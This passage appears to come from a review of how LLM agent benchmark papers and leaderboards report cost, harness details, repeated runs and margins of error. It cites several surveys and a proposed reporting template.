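Few of the well-known benchmark papers meet this standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) checked eight papers on agents, including those for AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena. None reported the cost of running the agents, and none fully specified the harness. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70 out of 1, partly because it counts the different ways attempts ended. The scores are rough because only one person assigned them, using just the abstract and the project's code page for OSWorld. The harness requirements are also strict, since a paper has to identify the exact build of the software environment.

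*FlyAOC* (2026) notes that five of the same papers, including AgentBench and OSWorld, give success rates without margins of error. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often measure a success rate with a single run and seldom report how many runs they used.

All eight papers date from 2023 and 2024, but newer work also reports these measures unevenly. The saved runs from *EComAgentBench*, a shopping test released in June 2026, include the number of tool calls but not tokens, caching, retries or latency. ClawBench reports resource use much more fully, giving cost, tokens, calls and time for every model and separate times for successes and failures. But live websites make each run expensive, so the researchers did few repeats. *AstaBench* (2025), which tests agents on scientific research, publishes costs, 95% margins of error and a frontier together. The *Open Agent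 Leaderboard* publishes both a ranking and a frontier of accuracy and spending.

These are still exceptions among public leaderboards, most of which rank agents by one outcome measure, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a November survey of agents for the physical world, found the same imbalance in that field, where researchers usually report success but often leave out what it cost.

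The surveys mostly recommend better reporting without settling on a format. Xu wants cost, latency, robustness and safety violations published alongside success, and the ICLR guide calls for a standard way to report cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template with fields for the step limit, harness version, attempts per task, tokens, time, dollar cost and types of failure. For two existing harnesses, they also wrote additions of about 30 lines each that save this information automatically at the end of a run. The template would still need fields for reasoning effort, margin of error, and the separate costs of successes and failures.
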